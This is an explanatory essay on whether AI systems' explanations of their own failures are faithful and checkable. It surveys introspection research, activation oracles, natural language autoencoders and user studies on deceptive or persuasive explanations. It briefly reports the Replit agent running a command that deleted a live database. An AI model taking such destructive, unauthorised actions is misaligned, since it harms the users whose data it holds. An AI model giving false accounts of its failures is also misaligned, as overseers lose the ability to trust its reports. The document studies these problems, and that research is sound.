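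Bonin and colleagues found the same gap when they used a vision-language model to diagnose the locked-door failures. They showed Qwen3-VL, a fairly small model, the first and last images of each attempt and asked, in three different wordings, whether a particular hand had acted too late. For a late tool hand, the model's answers scored 0.98 with one wording and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with another. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored about 0.98 for either hand, so the activations contained the information even when the wording of the question led to poor answers.

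The model was diagnosing a robot, not itself, so this is indirect evidence about self-explanation. But it shows why an honest-sounding answer to "Why did you do that?" is hard to interpret, since a user can't know whether another wording would have produced a different answer. Developers who want to warn users about likely errors may do better to read the activations directly and display a number, as the scout robot did with its confidence.

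Researchers have also trained models to describe their own workings. Li and colleagues, for example, trained models to describe their internal features and the causal relations between them. *Can LLMs Introspect* (2026) reviews several such studies, which concluded that models explain their own internals better than other models can. The paper disputes that this amounts to introspection. It argues that the advantage is to be expected, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model would first have to learn to interpret them.

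Whether the advantage counts as introspection matters little for failure explanations. If a model with this training describes its own workings more accurately than an outsider can, for whatever reason, then Sarkar's conclusion is too strong for such models. The results do not carry over to a chatbot without this training. The training also needs examples in which someone already knows the true cause. Researchers can create these by planting a fault, but ordinary conversations rarely provide them.

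*Can LLMs Introspect* adds that in one such case, an observer who could sample many of the model's choices could estimate the same facts from outside. This limits how much self-explanation can contribute. A warehouse manager with a few hundred of the robot's readings could discover that gloss was the problem without asking the robot. The robot's own account is most valuable before there have been enough failures for anyone to see the pattern.

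### Translating activations into words

Researchers have also tried to extract the information without relying on the model's own account. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Their training tasks included predicting the text around the point where the activations came from and answering questions about the other model's instructions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such oracles can recover information that researchers had secretly trained into a model, even in situations unlike the oracle's training.

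*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether activations represent a concept and whether an oracle can put it into words. An oracle can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training, so if it finds no sign that a model knew it was breaking a rule, that is only weak evidence that the model did not know.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic has built for several of its Claude models, describe a model's activations in English without needing questions. A copy of the model writes the description, and a second network tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have preserved. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the systems for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 recover about 60 to 80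 per cent of the activations by the standard measure.

A description can be good enough to reconstruct the activations without being true. Suppose the first network wrote "a rainy Tuesday" whenever the model was processing a glossy label, and the second learned to turn that phrase back into the right activations. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false, because the measure only compares the reconstructed activations with the originals and doesn't check whether the description is true.

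*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment in which Chalnev used such descriptions to pick the right activations from 1,000 candidates, succeeding 95.7 per cent of the time. But simple classifiers applied directly to the activations sorted them into categories better than the system that wrote the descriptions. Chalnev concluded that the 95.7 per cent result mostly showed that the cycle of encoding and decoding worked, not that the descriptions were good.

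Engineers can use these tools to form hypotheses about why a system failed. For example, if a description of an agent's activations before a deletion mentions an empty database, engineers would still need to test whether empty results make the agent more likely to delete things.

### The right condition for the wrong reason

Faithfulness concerns the mechanism that caused a failure, but a user deciding what to check needs to know the condition under which failures occur. An account can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot's lamp causes glare that hides some of the digits on glossy labels. As in the earlier example, the robot misreads 16 of 20 glossy labels and 4 of 80 matt ones, a check takes one minute, and an uncaught error wastes ten. Suppose a skylight also shines on a quarter of the labels of each kind but has no effect on the errors.

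| What the robot reports | Mechanism | Condition | Minutes lost if the worker believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Glare hides the digits on glossy labels" | Right | Right | 60 |
| "Glossy labels have print too small for me" | Wrong | Right | 60 |
| "Glare hides the digits under the skylight" | Right | Wrong | 175 |
| "Tears hide the digits on torn labels" | Wrong | Wrong | 195 |

The worker who believes the print is too small checks the 20 glossy labels and does exactly as well as the one who knows about the glare. The worker who blames the skylight is right that glare is the problem, but checks 25 labels, catches five errors and misses 15. The skylight explanation is more faithful than the one about small print, but it leaves the worker's trust far worse calibrated.

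The mechanism starts to matter when something changes. If an engineer replaces the lamp, a worker who knew that glare caused the errors will expect fewer of them, while one who blamed small print will keep checking glossy labels unnecessarily. The mechanism also matters to anyone repairing the robot, just as it determined whether the robot at the locked door should push harder or sooner.

Researchers can test whether a condition named in a system's account makes the failure more likely, even if they don't know the mechanism. To test the Replit agent's account, they could run the agent many times on copies of a database, with empty query results in half of the runs, and count how often it deleted data. If it did so more often after empty results, users would know when to watch it, whether or not "panic" describes anything that happened inside the model. If it did not, the account would not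 help them predict deletions.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the company's main remedy, which was that it would automatically separate development databases from those holding live data. According to SaaStr, the agent would work only on the development copy by default. This remedy did not depend on knowing why the agent ran the command, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it.

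## Whether users can tell a true explanation from a plausible one

Most failures can't be fixed as simply as Replit's, so the user has to decide whether to believe the system's explanation of what went wrong.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists plausibility, faithfulness and utility as measures of an explanation's quality. Utility is whether the explanation helps people reach a goal, such as making a better decision. Users can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but they usually lack the information needed to judge faithfulness.

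Most experiments on this problem use explanations of outputs, in which a system gives reasons for an answer that may be wrong. If the explanation is false, it can lead people to accept a wrong answer. An explanation of a failure names a cause after the user already knows that something went wrong, so a false one can lead the user to watch for the wrong thing next time.

### False reasons for wrong answers

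Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the label, while others also read an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-3 that argued for the label whether or not it was right.

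With news headlines, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40 per cent each.

False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They were not necessarily more convincing, because ratings may just have had more room to move towards them. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards an honest explanation but three points towards a false one.

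Explanations can have a similar effect when nobody intends to deceive. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' (2025) *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot, whose replies came from real AI products and were right half the time. People agreed with the chatbot more often when it explained its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

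Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They showed high school graduates problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Few of the participants could solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from an AI, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

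| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

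Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided arguments and the model's reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw nothing, but no more wrong ones, and they judged as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the largest gap in the third column could be due to chance. It is clearer that every group did badly, since guessing would have scored 50 per cent and no group scored much above 60.

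### Why a plausible account misleads

An explanation can make people feel they understand a system without making them better at judging it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate six job applicants with help from an algorithm. Its scores were accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, affected each score.

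For the low scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards too, so that the chart contradicted the applicant's CV on the same page. One chart showed English skills counting against a fluent applicant. Although the contradiction should have alerted people to the error, those with charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those without. The charts made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores.

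The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in how far people moved from the inaccurate scores. People with charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for the others, but they were no better at spotting the errors.

People also tend to overrate how well they understand complex mechanisms, a related tendency that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they try to describe it step by step. Hearing an explanation can produce the same overconfidence, because people easily mistake following each sentence for understanding the mechanism. A worker who hears that a robot's camera was smudged may feel the matter is settled and never ask why the same camera read the previous box correctly.

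The feeling that an explanation helped is also a poor guide to where the explanation came from. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, in 83 per cent of responses, although a different model had written them after the fact. They rated the full reasoning helpful least often, in 56.5 per cent of responses, although it came from the model that had produced the answer.

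People judged answers more accurately when they found the full reasoning unhelpful (67 per cent correct) than when they found it helpful (56 per cent correct). They accepted 36 per cent of the answers when they found the reasoning unhelpful and 87 per cent when they found it helpful.

Fluency and detail mislead people because someone who can explain a subject smoothly and in detail usually knows something about it. Listeners reasonably treat both as signs of competence, but language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and point out that companies often train models on people's preferences. This training can therefore directly reward the signs of competence.

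*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly from Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds had noticed a chatbot making something up, and more than half of these said that the poor quality of the content had given it away. A well-written falsehood would lack that sign, so the survey cannot show how many falsehoods people missed. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

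### When people catch the error

People react strongly to a false explanation when they can see that it is false. In Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues' (2025) *What Did My Car Say?*, 232 people watched videos from inside a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions as it drove. One scene had three versions, and the car drove identically and well in all of them. In the accurate version, it announced that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In the second, it wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. In the third, it also misstated the action, announcing that it was merging right.

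| Explanation | Would rely on the car | Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 37% | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Wrong reason | 24% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Wrong action and reason | 16% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Every participant watched all three versions of each scene, which made the errors easier to notice than they would be on a real journey. Even so, the result is very different from that of the job applicant study. Anyone can easily see whether a pedestrian or a cyclist is in the road.

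The passengers had no way to find out whether the explanations came from the system driving the car or from a separate program. If the car really mistook pedestrians for cyclists, they had good reason to worry about what else it might misidentify. If a separate program wrote the commentary, its mistakes were no evidence about the driving, and the passengers were wrong to lose confidence in a car that drove well.

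The form of an explanation can also affect how easily people notice an error. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 280 people screened X-ray images of baggage with an AI that was right 12 times, then wrong three times, then right 24 times. The researchers chose errors that an untrained person could spot by looking closely. Some participants saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Others saw similar past images, and a control group saw no explanation.

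When the AI made the three errors, the odds that people agreed with it were about 70 per cent lower with the map than with the past images, and people with the map made more accurate decisions. The map showed them where to look, so they could see that the highlighted object was harmless. The past images all came from the category the AI had chosen, so when it reported a knife, people saw much the same pictures of knives whether or not it was right.

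There was no clear sign that the map was better than no explanation, so it may only have done less harm than the past images. It also didn't help when the AI missed an object, because there was nothing to highlight and the AI reported only that it had detected nothing. In those cases, people who could choose whether to see explanations asked for them far less often than when the AI raised a false alarm.

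Users have fewer chances to check a language model's answer by looking, but some explanations contain clues that the answer is wrong. In a preliminary study with 16 people by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also said that each had hosted them twice. In the main experiment, people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

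Links to sources are more dependable than explanations. In the same experiment, they lowered agreement with wrong answers. They also raised agreement with right answers, though less than explanations did. One participant in the preliminary study had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until the sources revealed the mistake.

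Sources help only people who look at them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) let people inspect the evidence behind an AI's fact-checks. They did so less often when the AI also gave an explanation in words, but they did look at the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. So people are probably least likely to check the most convincing false explanations.

Faulty logic can also expose a false explanation. Danry and colleagues sorted their false explanations by whether the conclusion would follow if the reasons were true. When it would not follow, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less. For true headlines, whether the conclusion followed made no significant difference.

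Knowledge helps people judge an AI's claims if they actually have it. In the exam experiment, people who said they knew the answer to a problem had to write it down before they saw the AI's. Without any explanation, they judged 80 per cent of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 47 per cent for people who said they could not solve the problem. But in Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after reading a false explanation. Writing down an answer may have helped people in the exam experiment by giving them something specific to compare with the AI's.

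### False reasons for failures

These results apply only partly to failures. An explanation cannot persuade a worker to accept a box they already know is wrong, so it can do less harm at that moment. But the illusion of understanding and the appeal of fluent text should affect the worker much as they do with answers, and the worker has less reason to check the explanation because the decision about that box has been made. Users also usually hear only one account of a failure. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

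Two trust repair experiments included false explanations but did not test whether people could detect them. Workers in Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment could disprove the robot's denial by comparing two serial numbers, and they rated the robot lower on integrity when it denied the error than when it gave an explanation. Participants in the hospital delivery experiment could not inspect the things the robot blamed, and denial preserved their trust better than its other replies did. The experiments differed in many other ways, but the contrast fits the findings on answers.

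Researchers could directly test whether users can tell true explanations from plausible ones by adapting an experiment in which Das and colleagues asked people to name the cause and remedy of simulated robot failures. They could replace some of the true explanations with false ones and count how many people named the false cause. Because participants saw the scene from three angles, they should reject a false claim that an object was hidden more often than a false claim about a fault inside the robot.

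### What makes a failure explanation checkable

Users can check an explanation of a failure if it names a condition they can observe and makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. They need the condition to know which cases to examine. Without a prediction that could fail, any result would fit the explanation, so the results would not be evidence for it.

Suppose the warehouse robot reports "I misread glossy labels", and the worker thinks this is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the robot misreads 80 per cent of glossy labels, as in the earlier example. If gloss is irrelevant, it misreads 20 per cent of them, the same as any other label. Each glossy label it misreads multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 4 (0.8/0.2), and each one it reads correctly divides them by 4. After three misreadings in a row, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of the explanation, and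 the worker has spent three minutes checking.

"My camera was smudged, but it is clean now" also predicts that errors will become rarer. Suppose the error rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent if the explanation is true and stays at 20 per cent if it is false. Each correct reading then multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the worker would need about 24 correct readings in a row to reach the same confidence. "I had a technical problem" makes no specific prediction, so the readings don't change the odds that it is true.

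The same test applies to other systems. Here are two explanations that a household robot might give and one from a chatbot.

| Explanation | What the user can observe | What should happen if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: "I dropped the glass because it was wet" | Whether a glass is wet | The robot drops wet glasses more often than dry ones |
| Robot: "I dropped the glass because of a calibration error" | Nothing | Nothing specific |
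| Chatbot: "I got her birth date wrong because I confused two politicians with the same name" | Whether another politician has that name | The wrong date is the other politician's birthday |

The owner can test the first explanation by handing the robot a few wet and dry plastic cups. If the robot drops wet and dry cups equally often, the explanation is probably false. An engineer with access to the robot's calibration records might be able to check the second explanation, but the owner cannot, so whether an explanation can be checked depends on who hears it.

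Unusually, the user can check the chatbot's explanation against the mistake itself. If the wrong date belongs to nobody of that name, the explanation is wrong. If it is the other politician's birthday, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But this confirms only the cause of one error. To find out whether shared names are a failure condition, the user would have to ask about several people who share a name with somebody well known and several who do not, and look up the answers.

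This test shows whether users can find out for themselves if an explanation helps them decide what to check, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is true. The explanation that blamed small print for the trouble with glossy labels passes even though it is wrong about the mechanism, and the one about calibration might fail even though it is true.

Users also have to make the effort to check. The participants who rated job applicants had the CV and the chart on the same page, but the charts still drew them towards the wrong scores. Designers could make checking easier by having the system state its prediction, for example "I expect to misread at least two of the next three glossy labels." At the error rates above, this prediction would be correct about 90 per cent of the time if the explanation were true and about 10 per cent if gloss were irrelevant.

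Users can test an explanation of a system's failures only where they can find out whether each output was right. Someone who is told that a skin cancer detector is less accurate on blurred photographs can see which photographs are blurred, but needs the confirmed diagnoses to check whether the detector makes more mistakes on them.
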